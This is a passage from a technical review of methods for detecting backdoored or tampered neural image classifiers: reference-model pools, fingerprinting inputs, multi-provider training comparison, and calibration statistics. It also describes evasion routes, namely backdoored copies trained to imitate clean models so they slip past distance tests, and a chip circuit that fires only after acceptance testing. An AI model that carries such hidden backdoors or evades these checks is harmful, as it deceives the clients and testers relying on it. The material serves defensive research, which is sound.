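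The delivered model's score is its median distance from the clean models in the pool. The authority sets the threshold where it best separates the clean and backdoored models of the pool, as measured by Youden's J:

J = true positive rate − false positive rate

J is 1 for perfect separation and 0 for guessing.

The result depends heavily on which pictures the authority uses. It doesn't know what content triggers the backdoor, so Berta and colleagues generate pictures from the delivered model itself, a technique called model inversion. It has two steps:

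1. Take a real picture of class *y* and its latent vector *h*. Search for another latent vector *h\** that the head assigns to *y* with high probability but that points in a different direction from *h*. The search minimises γ · cos(*h*, *h\**) − p_y(*h\**), where p_y is the probability of class *y* and γ is 0.1.
2. Train a small image-generating network until its picture produces a latent vector close to *h\** and the model assigns the picture to class *y*.

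The result is a picture that the model confidently labels *y* although it looks unlike ordinary members of *y*. For the model with the altered "horse" class, the pictures looked like fruit. FreeEagle produces only latent vectors, but here the authority needs a picture, because a latent vector from one network has no fixed meaning in another. Berta and colleagues made ten pictures per class and discarded any that the model labeled with less than 50% confidence.

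### What the mystery shopping test caught

The table gives J for several sets of pictures and for four existing detectors. "Robust" models went through adversarial training, in which the trainer alters each picture slightly to mislead the model and trains on the altered version.

| Pictures or rival method | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, robust | Imagenette, ordinary | Imagenette, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
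| Inverted pictures | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Test pictures | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Test pictures altered to mislead the model | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Random noise | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| ModelDiff | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| K-Arm | 0.36 | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SODA | 0.07 | 0.64 | not run | not run |

Imagenette is a set of ten ImageNet classes. K-Arm, a successor to Neural Cleanse, looks for small triggers, which these backdoors do not have. SCALE-UP checks whether predictions stay the same when pixels are made brighter, and SODA looks for one class that behaves differently from the rest. None of the three uses a reference pool, so part of the gap comes from the authority's extra information. With the same pool, the gap was much smaller for ModelDiff, another way of measuring the distance between two models.

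The scores are probably a little optimistic, since Berta and colleagues chose the cosine distance and the standard deviation using some of the same pools. Each score was also computed on only 28 models. A J of 0.86 means that 26 of the 28 decisions were correct, and even a perfect score is compatible with a true J of about 0.80. Enlarging the pool made little difference unless the pool was very small.

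Test pictures gave similar results on other network designs, with a J of 1.00 for a vision transformer and 0.86 for ConvNeXt. Inverted pictures were less reliable, scoring 0.21 on ConvNeXt and 0.07 on a face-recognition task with 100 people. The authority can avoid such cases because it chooses the task. For models with a semantic backdoor in all ten classes, every set of pictures except noise gave a J of 1.00, while SODA, which needs one class to stand out, scored 0.14 on ordinary models.

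### A provider who knows the method

A provider who knows how the authority measures distance can train against it. In Berta and colleagues' version of this attack, the provider first trains a clean model and then a backdoored copy with the loss

α · ℓ( y, f(x) ) + (1 − α) · d(x)

where d(x) is the cosine distance between the logits of the copy and the clean model. The second term applies only to ordinary pictures, so the copy imitates the clean model everywhere except on the trigger content. A small α hides the backdoor better but also makes it less likely to work.

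Test pictures then become much less useful, because the provider has trained the two models to agree on pictures like these. Inverted pictures worked better. Berta and colleagues tested 25 clean and 25 backdoored models, 15 of which used this attack. With a pool of 180 models, J was 0.72 for inverted pictures, or 43 correct decisions out of 50, and 0.48 for test pictures. With pools of 28 models, J still averaged 0.68 for inverted pictures.

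Universal Litmus Patterns scored 0.28 on the same 50 models after training on the pool of 180, but this was far fewer models than Kolouri and colleagues used, and the method was not designed for semantic backdoors. With inverted pictures, thresholds set on ordinary backdoored models also worked against most of the adaptive ones, so the authority did not need to foresee the attack exactly. Berta and colleagues caution that a better attack may exist.

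### The price of a collection

For TrojAI, Reese and colleagues needed 5 to 10 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, to train even a simple image model. At that rate, training 2,000 models on one card would take between one and two years, and training 28 models would take 6 to 12 days. Adversarial training requires more computation, and Berta and colleagues estimate that their method takes about a hundred times as much as training one model. MNTD reduces the computation by using small, inaccurate shadow models.

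A tester with more computing power still does not know which attacks to include. In one TrojAI round, the organisers could vary settings to produce about 900 million different models, and they analysed about 300. Detectors trained on such samples often overfit to them, and adapting a technique from images to text took the TrojAI teams considerable work. The mystery shopping pool is similarly limited because its backdoors all came from adding one category of unrelated pictures to a class, and a provider could add very different content.

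A model can also be far from clean models for an innocent reason. If a provider trains for fewer rounds than agreed, or overlooks an instruction, the authority may flag a model that has no backdoor. Berta and colleagues reply that customers would want to know about such lapses too, but accusing a provider of a lapse is much less serious than accusing it of planting a backdoor.

Training a collection of models is most worthwhile for someone who tests many models. A repository could use one collection to test every digit classifier it receives, and an authority could use one to test many providers by sending them the same order, as long as the task stays secret. A single client gains less, because if it can train 14 clean models itself, it doesn't need the contractor. It could avoid building a pool by repeating the job with several providers, as Jia and colleagues propose. Relying on an authority's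 result is risky, because a provider that delivered a clean model to an authority posing as a customer may still put a backdoor in the next customer's model.

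## Comparing the model with a second copy

A tester with a second copy of the model knows what output to expect for any input, rather than having to guess how a clean network would respond to noise or an optimised image. The source of the second copy determines what the comparison can prove. A client that trusts its own copy can check whether a host has altered the deployed one, while a client without a trusted copy can hire several providers and compare their work. Either comparison can miss tampering in the chip that runs the model.

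### Stored answers to sensitive pictures

A client that can read the deployed weights can compare them with its own copy. If the model runs on a cloud service or inside a device, the client can often only send queries. Asking the host for a hash, a short code computed from the file, doesn't help because a dishonest host can compute it from the original file while serving a different one. The client therefore has to send inputs whose correct answers it recorded in advance.

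Ordinary pictures work poorly for this, because a careful attacker leaves the answers to them unchanged. In 2019, He, Zhang and Lee, in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed searching for pictures whose outputs change most when any weight changes. Let f(W, x) be the model's outputs for picture *x* with weights W, and let ΔW be the attacker's change. If the change is small,

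f(W + ΔW, x) − f(W, x) ≈ J(x) ΔW

where J(x) lists the rate at which each output changes with each weight. The client doesn't know ΔW, so the search maximises the overall size of J(x):

S(x) = Σ_i Σ_k ( ∂f_i / ∂w_k )²

S(x) is the squared Frobenius norm of J(x). If the weight changes were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance *s*², the average squared change in the outputs would be *s*² · S(x). A real attack is not random, so it may not change the answer for a particular picture, which is one reason to use several pictures.

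The search starts from a real picture and adjusts its pixels to raise S(x). It keeps the picture close to the original, so that the host can't easily tell the query from a normal one. He, Zhang and Lee counted only the weights of the last layer, because all the attacks they considered change that layer. For a two-class network with a linear head whose outputs are probabilities, the objective then becomes

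S(x) = 4 p² (1 − p)² ( ‖h‖² + 1 )

where *p* is the probability of one class and *h* is the latent vector. For latent vectors of equal length, a picture with probabilities of 50% and 50% is more than 600 times as sensitive as one with 99% and 1%. The search is therefore likely to push pictures towards the boundary between classes.

A single picture also leaves some weights untested. If a neuron's output is zero for that picture, changing the weights that multiply this output doesn't affect the answer. The client therefore generates a few hundred candidate pictures and picks from them one at a time, always taking the one that activates the most neurons that earlier picks didn't activate. It stores the chosen pictures with their correct labels. If the deployed model later returns a different label for any of them, someone has changed the model.

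The table shows how often this test missed an alteration when the host returned only the top label.

| Alteration | 1 picture | 2 pictures | 3 pictures | 5 pictures | 8 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a face-recognition model | 5.93% | 0.22% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Traffic-sign model that misreads stop signs | 12.26% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Traffic-sign model that reads "stop" as "100 km/h" | 2.20% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
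| CIFAR-10 model compressed to a quarter of its size | 48.93% | 15.56% | 4.72% | 0.83% | 0.04% |

The rates come from 10,000 random repetitions, apparently with one altered model per row, so they reflect the choice of pictures more than the variety of attacks. Results were also less favourable in a longer version of the compression trial, where a tester needed 18 pictures to bring the miss rate down to 0.1%. Sensitive pictures still did much better than ordinary ones. To reach the same 0.1%, a tester needed 28 ordinary pictures for the face-recognition backdoor and 125 for the first traffic-sign attack, but only two sensitive pictures for either.

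The stored answers, like a signature on a model file, show only whether the model has changed since the client recorded them, so they can't reveal a backdoor the contractor had already planted.

### Pictures near class boundaries

Other researchers aim for the boundary directly. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *TamperNN*, call their test inputs markers. If a share *p* of markers change label after an alteration, and they do so independently, then *s* markers detect the alteration with probability

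1 − (1 − p)^s

For a 99% chance of detection, a client needs 7 markers if *p* is 0.5, but 459 if *p* is 0.01.

In tests on handwritten digits, Le Merrer and Trédan compared ordinary test pictures with three kinds of marker. The first kind was pictures with each pixel randomly set to black or white. The second was test pictures whose labels changed when they added small random numbers to all the model's weights. The third was test pictures they had altered just enough to cross a decision boundary.

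Fewer than 2% of ordinary pictures changed label after compression, further training or the insertion of a watermark (a hidden mark of ownership). The boundary pictures revealed these changes best on average, followed by static. On one network, 79% of the boundary pictures changed label after the researchers set small weights to zero, and 86% did after watermarking. In a separate trial with a backdoored digit classifier, about 5% of ordinary pictures changed label, compared with 46% of the static images. By the formula above, ten queries would detect that backdoor about 41% of the time with ordinary pictures and 99.8% of the time with static.

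Static is much more useful here than in the tests that examine a single model. Training determines the class boundaries near real pictures but constrains them only loosely elsewhere, so changing the weights can move them a long way there. A clean network that labels most static "bird" causes no false alarm in this test, because the client's own copy does the same.

*PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) addresses a host that keeps the original model beside the altered one and can answer from the original if it recognises a test query. The method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures into short codes and rebuilds them. Small random changes to the codes produce natural-looking pictures near one of the model's decision boundaries. A trusted third party stores a large supply of these pictures and hands out a few at a time, each to be used once, so that the host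 cannot learn to recognise them. Creating the pictures requires only queries to the original model.

Testing with five such pictures detected all the backdoored and compressed models in the trials. Testing with one picture detected at least 76% of backdoored models on CIFAR-10 and at least 88% on CIFAR-100. The rate was probably higher on CIFAR-100 because its hundred classes have more boundaries for an attack to disturb.

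A picture can also sit where more than two classes meet. Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, alter a real picture to maximise

H = − Σ p_i log p_i

over *K* chosen classes, which makes those classes about equally probable. They also offer a proof that sensitivity grows with *K*, but it is weaker than it looks. It assumes that tampering changes each probability by zero on average, and the measure of sensitivity then reduces to the entropy H of the original prediction. That value would be the same if nobody had touched the model.

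If *K* classes tie exactly for a test picture and tampering is equally likely to put any of them on top, the picture's label changes with probability 1 − 1/K, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. The measured detection rates were lower but also rose with *K*. For an attack designed to change the model's label for one chosen CIFAR-10 picture, the detection rate with one test picture was 35.7% for two classes and 65.2% for ten. With five test pictures and a large enough *K*, Bai and colleagues detected every alteration they tried, including flipped bits in the weights. Their method took 3.9 seconds to make one test picture for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, compared with 17 seconds for PublicCheck and 141 seconds for sensitive samples.

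Knowing the method helps the host less than having the test pictures. When Bai and colleagues gave an attacker 1,000 of their test pictures, the attacker could train the altered model to answer all of them correctly, but the detection rate for fresh pictures fell by only about 10%. Training against sensitive samples made the altered model easier to detect. With one fresh picture, the miss rate for the first traffic-sign attack fell from 12.26% to 4.82%, because the extra training moved the model further from the original.

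### Harmless changes and rounding errors

None of these tests can distinguish a hostile change from a harmless one. Hosts often compress models to save memory and computing time, for example by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32 or by removing small weights. For one of Le Merrer and Trédan's digit classifiers, the 8-bit version was slightly more accurate than the original, 98.51% against 98.49%. The researchers still count it as tampering because the owner had not approved it.

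This is reasonable if the client is paying for the full model and wants to know whether the host has substituted a cheaper one. If the contract allows compression, the client should compress its own copy the same way and record the answers again. A client that doesn't know the host's exact procedure can't do this. It will see some labels change but can't tell whether compression or a backdoor caused the changes.

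Unauthorised compression can also be harder to catch than a backdoor, as He, Zhang and Lee found. Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues suggest that sensitive samples and compression methods use similar information. Pruning removes weights that carry weak signals, and a sensitive sample responds mostly to weights that carry strong ones. On compressed CIFAR-10 models, they report 98% detection with two of their own pictures and 84.4% with two sensitive samples. But 84.4% is also the rate in He, Zhang and Lee's 2019 paper, where the compression reduced the precision of the weights without removing any, so the 98% and 84.4% may not be comparable.

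Some changes are too small for any of these tests to detect. When Le Merrer and Trédan set every weight below 0.003 to zero in a digit classifier, its accuracy on the test images stayed the same. At a cut-off of 0.004, accuracy fell by 0.02 percentage points, but none of their 100 markers changed label.

He, Zhang and Lee promise zero false positives, but this holds only if the unaltered model always gives the same answer to the same picture. Different processors and software versions may add numbers in a different order and so round them differently. These tiny differences are most likely to change the label of a picture that sits almost exactly on a boundary. The client should therefore leave a small margin between the pictures and the boundary, or discard pictures whose labels differ between machines it trusts.

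The assumption already fails for language models served over the internet. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that providers may change their software and hardware for performance reasons, and that the probabilities returned for the same request vary. Simple statistics can still distinguish this variation from a real change to the model, even one as small as a single step of further training. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) adapted the boundary idea by using prompts for which two or more output tokens (words or pieces of words) tie as the most likely. Their test needs only the model's text output and costs a thirtieth as much as earlier methods.

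### Repeating parts of the training on several servers

A client who never had a trusted copy of the model can't record correct answers to test against. Jia and colleagues rely on agreement among providers instead. The client hires one primary server to do all the training in short stretches and downloads the current weights after each one. For a few randomly chosen stretches, it also sends the same starting weights and instructions to several other servers and compares the models they return.

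Honest servers return similar models because their training runs differ only in rounding and in random choices, such as the order of the training images. A server that plants a backdoor has to train the model on a second task, which moves its model away from the others. Short stretches of training leave less time for differences between the honest servers' models to accumulate.

Comparing the weights directly is risky because a dishonest server can use a low learning rate to change the model's behaviour while keeping the weights close to their starting values. Jia and colleagues prefer a measure called Zest. It hides random parts of some reference pictures and records how each model labels the altered versions. For each picture, it then fits a simple linear model that shows which parts matter to the labelling. The distance between the two original models is the distance between their fitted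 linear models.

Suppose the client uses 16 servers and assumes that at least 8 are honest. The test then works as follows:

1. Compute the distance between every pair of returned models, which gives 120 distances. At least 28 of them are between honest servers.
2. Sort the distances and find the 28 consecutive values with the smallest variance. These should be the honest pairs.
3. Take the 15 distances from the primary server to the others and look for 7 that fit this group, since an honest primary has at least 7 honest partners.
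4. Compare the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution. Reject the primary server if the *p*-value is below 0.01.

The client can check any other server in the same way. The main trial used 8 honest servers and 8 malicious ones, each with a different backdoor. Over 15 runs with different datasets and settings, the test classified 239 of 240 servers correctly, or 99.6%. The only error was an honest server with a *p*-value of 0.002, so the test flagged all 120 malicious servers and 1 of 120 honest ones. The paper's summary gives 99.6% as the share of malicious providers identified, but it is the accuracy across all servers.

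The result is more impressive because some of the backdoors were deliberately weak, with success rates only slightly better than chance. Neural Cleanse, by contrast, missed half of the backdoored models when the attacker used a hundredth of the normal learning rate on the poisoned pictures. Jia and colleagues also tested attackers who trained a separate honest model and pushed the backdoored one to imitate it. This reduced the Zest distance but never brought it into the range for honest models, even when the attacker knew the reference pictures.

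#### How many honest servers the test needs

The test needs about six honest servers to judge more than 95% of servers correctly, whether there are 8 servers in total or 22. The main reason is that fewer honest servers give the test too few distances to compare. With three honest servers, it compares two distances with three others, and its smallest possible *p*-value is 0.2, however different the two sets are. With four, the minimum is 0.024, still above the threshold of 0.01, and with five it is 0.002.

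If only three servers are available, the client can send each the same job five times and treat the results as coming from 15 servers. This worked in a trial with one malicious server. But the malicious server's five models share one backdoor, as if five providers had colluded. Colluding models can be more similar to each other than honest ones are, so if they make up half the total or more, the test may classify them as honest and flag the others as malicious.

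Each simulated server in the trials ran on its own physical machine with its own random seed, so the method tolerates ordinary numerical differences. But when Jia and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold, honest models drifted so far apart that the test could no longer identify them as a group. Real providers may also use more varied hardware than a laboratory does, and the client would need to check that this doesn't have the same effect.

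#### What the client pays for

The client repeats only some stretches, so the test can miss a backdoor planted in the others. If an attacker needs to corrupt only a single training step, the chance of checking that step is

m · k / T

where *m* is the number of repeated stretches, *k* is the number of steps in each and *T* is the total number of steps. The extra work is m · k · (n − 1) steps for *n* servers. One CIFAR-10 job had 45 stretches of 2,000 steps. Repeating five of them on six servers adds 50,000 steps, or 56% of the original job, and gives an 11% chance of checking any given step.

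Most attackers would need to corrupt more stretches, because a backdoor tends to fade if later training doesn't reinforce it. If the attacker corrupts ten of the 45 stretches, the client has a 73% chance of repeating at least one of them. The client receives the trained model at the end, so it only has to run the stretches it repeats.

### Cross-examining two finished models

*Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) requires only two providers. Each trains a complete model on the same data, and the client then searches for a pattern that makes the two models disagree. As in Neural Cleanse, the search adjusts a mask and a pattern, keeping both small. It tries to push the suspect model towards a particular output while making the two models' internal features as different as possible.

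To compare features whose positions differ between networks, Wang, Liang and colleagues use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which looks at how each model groups the pictures. For each model, the client builds a table K of the similarity between every pair of pictures, based on the model's features and adjusted so that the average is zero. Then

CKA = tr(K₁K₂) / √( tr(K₁²) · tr(K₂²) )

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The result is 1 if the two tables are proportional and falls as they diverge. In the fourth group of layers of a ResNet18, the value was 0.872 for clean models and 0.427 for backdoored ones. The search aims to lower the CKA, although the objective printed in the paper has the sign that would raise it.

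Two clean models can also respond differently to an odd-looking pattern, so the client trains each model a little further on a tenth of the clean data. A planted backdoor usually weakens during this training, while a natural weakness tends to remain. The client flags a model if the pattern's success rate falls by more than 20 percentage points. In six test settings, the search alone wrongly flagged 10% to 30% of clean models. With this step added, the rate fell to zero and the client missed no additional backdoors.

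In trials on ResNet18 with 20 clean and 20 backdoored models per attack, Lie Detector flagged every backdoored model and no clean ones in five of six combinations of attack and dataset. In the sixth, where the attack computes a separate trigger for each picture, the detection rate was 97.5% and the false positive rate was 5%. A detection rate of 97.5% is impossible with 20 models, so it may be an average over several runs or the share of all 40 models judged correctly.

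Lie Detector doesn't require either provider to be honest, but it works best if at least one is. If both models contain the same backdoor, their features may be similar on the trigger, and the client would have to rely on the rest of the search. The client therefore needs providers who are unlikely to collude. Numerical differences between the models matter little, because the method is designed for separately trained models and even allows different network designs. Its main weakness is that it assumes the providers don't know how the client will test their models. Jia and colleagues tested their method against attackers who knew it, so their results are stronger evidence of protection against a determined opponent.

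Neither method protects a client whose own training data contain a backdoor, because every honest provider's model would have it too. A provider might also hide a backdoor in the random choices made during training, a possibility cryptographers have studied in proofs about undetectable backdoors.

### Tampering in the chip

A client can test the weights thoroughly and still receive wrong answers from the finished product. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor split between the model and the chip that runs it. A slight change to the model makes a few neurons respond strongly to the trigger, but the model still classifies a picture containing the trigger correctly. A small circuit added to the chip detects the neurons' response and changes the final answer.

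| | Share of triggered pictures that receive the attacker's label |
|---|---|
| Altered model on an ordinary processor | at most 0.6% |
| Same model on the altered chip | 93% to 100% |

Neural Cleanse and MNTD flagged none of these models when Amgain and colleagues tested them without the chip. Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that changes the model's answer, and these weights contain no such trigger. Most of the tests described so far have the same limitation. Head probing, for example, can detect flipped bits in the stored weights but not a circuit that acts only after the head has finished. Warnecke and colleagues' altered processor likewise makes the product behave differently from the model file.

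The client therefore has to test the model on the chip that will run it in practice. *CheckNet* (2019) offers a kind of checksum for computations on untrusted devices, which detected attacks with an AUC of 0.88 to 0.99. The client could also use stored answers to detect whether a manufacturer had altered a model the client trained itself. Amgain and colleagues did not try this. Custom chips often use less precise numbers, so some labels near a decision boundary might change even without tampering.

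Testing the whole system is necessary but may not be enough. Amgain and colleagues tested the assembled system with two detectors designed to recognise triggered pictures from the system's outputs, and neither did much better than chance. Ordinary or random inputs are unlikely to activate the circuit, and an attacker could design it to activate only after the device has processed a certain number of inputs, so that the device works correctly during acceptance tests.

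Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers behind the attack, told Help Net Security that a defence would need to inspect the manufactured chip and monitor the model's internal behaviour during use (*A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*). Inspection is difficult because the added circuits take up at most about 0.1% of the chip's area, which is within normal manufacturing variation.

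The attack requires access to the chip's design or manufacture. Amgain and colleagues studied custom chips of the kind found in cars, phones and other small devices, but not the general-purpose graphics cards that most cloud services use. A client who runs a downloaded model on its own standard hardware has much less reason to worry about this attack than a carmaker that orders both the model and the chip from outside suppliers.

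## Setting the threshold and counting the errors

Most of these tests reduce a model to a number, such as the size of a mask or a class's average confidence, and the tester has to decide how extreme that number must be before rejecting the model. The tester can set the cut-off using the other classes of the same network, a mix of known clean and backdoored models, or clean models alone, depending on which models they have.

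### Comparing the classes of one network

A tester with a single network can compare its classes with each other. In Neural Cleanse, Wang and colleagues do this with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the values from their own median. For a class with mask size δ_i, the anomaly index is

index_i = |δ_i − median(δ)| / (1.4826 · MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal the standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution. The rule flags a class if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

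Suppose a ten-class network has mask sizes of 96, 101, 88, 105, 110, 92, 99, 103, 94 and 25. The median is 97.5, and the median distance from it is 5.5. The class with the mask of 25 lies 72.5 below the median, so its index is 72.5 / (1.4826 × 5.5), or about 8.9. No other class exceeds 1.6. With the mean and standard deviation, the same class would score only 2.7, because the small mask inflates the standard deviation.

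Wang and colleagues take an index above 2 to mean that the class has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. That is roughly fair for a single class, but the rule checks every class. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the centre. At that rate, a clean network with ten classes would have a 21% chance of at least one false alarm, and one with 43 classes would have a 63% chance.

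Real mask sizes are not normally distributed. They can't fall below zero, which shortens the lower tail. In the clean version of the face-recognition network with 1,283 people, no class reached an index of 2, but in the backdoored version the rule wrongly tagged 23 classes, close to the 29 that a normal distribution would give. In *CBD* (2023), Xiang, Xiong and Li ran Neural Cleanse on 20 clean networks for each of three datasets. It wrongly flagged 20% of the networks for traffic signs, 20% for CIFAR-10 and 40% for house numbers.

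The rule gets worse as the number of classes falls. With two classes, both mask sizes are equally far from the median, so the index is always 0.67 and the rule can never flag a network. With three, it flags the smallest mask whenever the gap between the smallest and middle masks is at least about three times the gap between the middle and largest. If clean mask sizes were normally distributed, the rule would flag nearly a quarter of clean three-class networks. Clean masks also tend to be smaller when there are few classes, so a trigger's small mask is harder to distinguish from them.

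Several target classes cause a different problem, because they shift the median and widen the MAD. If the attacker in the example had also reduced the first three masks to 25, the index of the four targets would be 3.2. With a fifth target it would drop to 0.67, and the rule would flag none of them. In real networks, detection failed before half the classes were targets. Wang and colleagues could detect up to 3 backdoored classes out of 10 in a digit-recognition model, 24 out of 65 in one face-recognition model and 375 out of 1,283 in another.

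### Fitting the cut-off to known models

A tester who has other clean and backdoored models can score them and set the threshold between the two groups. Yu and colleagues did this for HTell with their set of 85 clean and 485 backdoored models. For each network design, they chose the threshold that caught the most backdoored models while flagging fewer than 5% of the clean ones.

The resulting cut-off applies only to similar models. For classifiers built on pre-trained encoders, the cut-off for average confidence was 0.179 on house numbers, or 1.8 times an even share across classes, and 0.081 on traffic signs, or 3.5 times an even share. A tester who applied the house-number cut-off to traffic signs would miss any target class with an average confidence between 0.081 and 0.179.

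Yu and colleagues fitted these two cut-offs to classifiers left over from the encoder trial, apparently 10 clean and 20 backdoored ones per dataset. With 10 clean models, a 5% limit means that none may exceed the threshold. The larger calibration set has the same weakness once the tester splits it by model design, because 85 clean models spread evenly over 12 designs leave about seven for each. In HTell's main trial, Yu and colleagues' two cut-offs still worked well on new models trained the same way.

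Calibration also assumes that the tester knows which models are clean, but someone who collects models from a public repository may not know this. Yu and colleagues therefore dropped the threshold and ranked the models by their HTell score. They measured the ranking by its average precision. For each backdoored model, they calculated the share of backdoored models among all those ranked at or above it, then averaged these shares. A ranking that places every backdoored model above every clean one scores 100%. If one clean model ranks first, followed by ten backdoored models, the score is 80%.

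The experiments covered four mixtures of backdoored and clean models for each of four network designs. With 10 backdoored and 100 clean CIFAR-10 models, average precision was 91% for ResNet18, 95% for EfficientNet and 100% for GoogleNet and SqueezeNet. The other mixtures gave 94% or more. On traffic signs, every result was above 99%. On CIFAR-10, the test also identified the right target class for 96% to 98% of the backdoored models.

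A repository could use such a ranking to decide which models to examine first with a slow test such as trigger reconstruction. But the ranking doesn't show where the cutoff between backdoored and clean models lies, or whether any models are backdoored. The scores are also comparable only among models of the same design trained for the same task, and many repositories may not have a hundred of those.

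### Clean models only: conformal p-values

A tester can avoid guessing at future attacks by calibrating on clean models alone. Conformal prediction, a general statistical method, turns their scores into a p-value. With *N* clean models, the p-value of a suspect model is

p = (1 + number of clean models that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If the suspect is clean and comparable to the others, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 models. The chance that p is at or below a chosen level α is therefore at most α, whatever the distribution of scores. The smallest possible p is 1/(N + 1), which occurs when the suspect outscores every clean model. A test at the 5% level therefore needs at least 19 clean models, and one at the 1% level needs at least 99. With ten clean models, p can't fall below 0.09.

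Xiang and colleagues built a detector, CBD, on this idea and proved that it catches certain attacks. It uses a statistic called the local dominant probability. To compute it, the tester takes one correctly classified picture per class, makes 1,024 copies of each with random noise of standard deviation σ, and records the share of copies that the network assigns to each class. The tester then averages each class's share over the pictures and keeps the largest average. In a clean four-class network where every noisy copy keeps its class, the result is 0.25. If a backdoor pulls 40% of the noisy copies from the other three classes into the target class, the result is (3 × 0.4 + 1) / 4, or 0.55.

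For calibration, the tester trains clean shadow models of the same design as the suspect on a small set of pictures, 5,000 to 10,000 in these trials. Let *c* be the shadow-model score that a suspect must exceed to be flagged. CBD is guaranteed to flag a backdoored model if

Δ < σ · [ Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(c) ]

Here Δ is the size of the trigger, the largest distance between a picture and its triggered version, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The trigger's robustness, π, is the share of noisy copies of a triggered picture that the network still assigns to the target class, for the picture where that share is lowest.

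The proof uses the overlap between noisy copies of the triggered and original pictures. If the trigger is robust, the network assigns most noisy copies of the triggered picture to the target class. If the trigger is also small, noisy copies of the original cover much of the same region, so the network must assign at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ) of them to the target class too. When that share exceeds *c*, so does the model's score, however the attacker trained the network.

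With σ = 1.14, which Xiang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, and *c* = 0.5, a trigger with a robustness of 0.9 is certain to be caught if its size is below 1.46. At a robustness of 0.6, the limit drops to 0.29. For comparison, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a 4×4 colour patch that changes each value by half the range has a size of about 3.5. The guarantee therefore mostly covers faint patterns spread over the whole picture. It also assumes a single trigger with a single target class.

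In the main certification trial, the triggers were random patterns no larger than 0.75, with 50 backdoored and 50 clean models per dataset.

| Dataset | Attacks the proof covers | Attacks caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| House numbers | 84% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet | 40% | 72% | 10% |

For the usual white-square patch on traffic signs, the strict version of CBD caught 75% of backdoored models, but the proof covered only 5%. CBD can't detect WaNet, an attack that warps the picture slightly, because the effect of the warping fades under noise. Class imbalance seems to do little harm. Adding 4,400 pictures of one class to a house-number dataset with 3,000 per class left the average score of clean models almost unchanged, at 0.43 compared with 0.45.

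The limit on false alarms requires that clean suspects score no higher, in general, than the shadow models. Xiang and colleagues found this to be true on all four datasets, since shadow models trained on little data tend to have higher scores. The same tendency makes the test too cautious, so they offer an adjustment that treats the highest-scoring shadow models as outliers and ignores them. This costs more than the nominal 5% level suggests. For 100 shadow models, their theorem gives these average limits on the false positive rate, next to the results for three common triggers:

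| Shadow models ignored | Average limit on false positives | Backdoored models caught | Clean CIFAR-10 models flagged | Other clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 78% | 0 of 20 | 0 of 40 |
| 10 | 14.9% | 86% | 4 of 20 | 0 of 40 |
| 20 | 24.8% | 89% | 5 of 20 | 0 of 40 |

The limit in the first row exceeds 5% because CBD's p-value leaves out the 1 in the numerator. This omission also lets CBD flag a suspect model using only ten shadow models, which the standard formula could not do. A clean suspect comparable to the ten would outscore them all one time in eleven.

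### What a small trial can establish

Many of the trials described so far had about 20 clean models per setting. In their test of poisoning rates, Yu and colleagues ran HTell on 20 clean ResNet18 networks and it flagged none. That doesn't mean the false positive rate is zero. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of no false alarms in 20 models is (1 − f)²⁰, and this stays above 5% until *f* reaches

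1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

A test that wrongly flags nearly 14% of clean models could therefore have produced the same result. For larger trials, the upper limit on this error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean models.

Neural Cleanse's original trial was even smaller. Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models, but two came from the same clean original, so there were only five distinct clean models. Zero false alarms in five is consistent with a true rate of up to 45%, so the 20% to 40% that Xiang and colleagues later measured doesn't contradict the original result. HTell's main trial gives a much more precise estimate. It produced 9 false alarms among 426 clean models, so the true rate is probably between about 1% and 4%, at least for models like those in the trial.

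### How many flagged models are really backdoored

Even an accurately measured error rate doesn't tell the tester how likely a flagged model is to have a backdoor. That also depends on the base rate, the share of backdoored models among all those tested. If the base rate is *b*,

P(backdoored | flagged) = b · TPR / [ b · TPR + (1 − b) · FPR ]

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Take HTell's 99.03% and 2.11%, and suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. Among 100,000 models, 100 are backdoored and the test flags 99 of them. It also flags about 2,108 of the 99,900 clean ones. Of the 2,207 flagged models, only about 4.5% are truly backdoored.

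| Backdoored models among those tested | Flagged models that are backdoored | Passed models that are backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97.9% | 0.98% |
| 1 in 10 | 83.9% | 0.11% |
| 1 in 100 | 32.2% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% | 0.001% |

Research trials contain a far higher share of backdoored models than any real collection is likely to. In HTell's main trial, 92% of the models were backdoored, so 99.8% of the flags were correct. Nobody knows the base rate in public repositories, but the absence of confirmed cases suggests it is low. A client with a specific reason to distrust its contractor should assume a higher rate and therefore treat a flag as much more likely to be correct.

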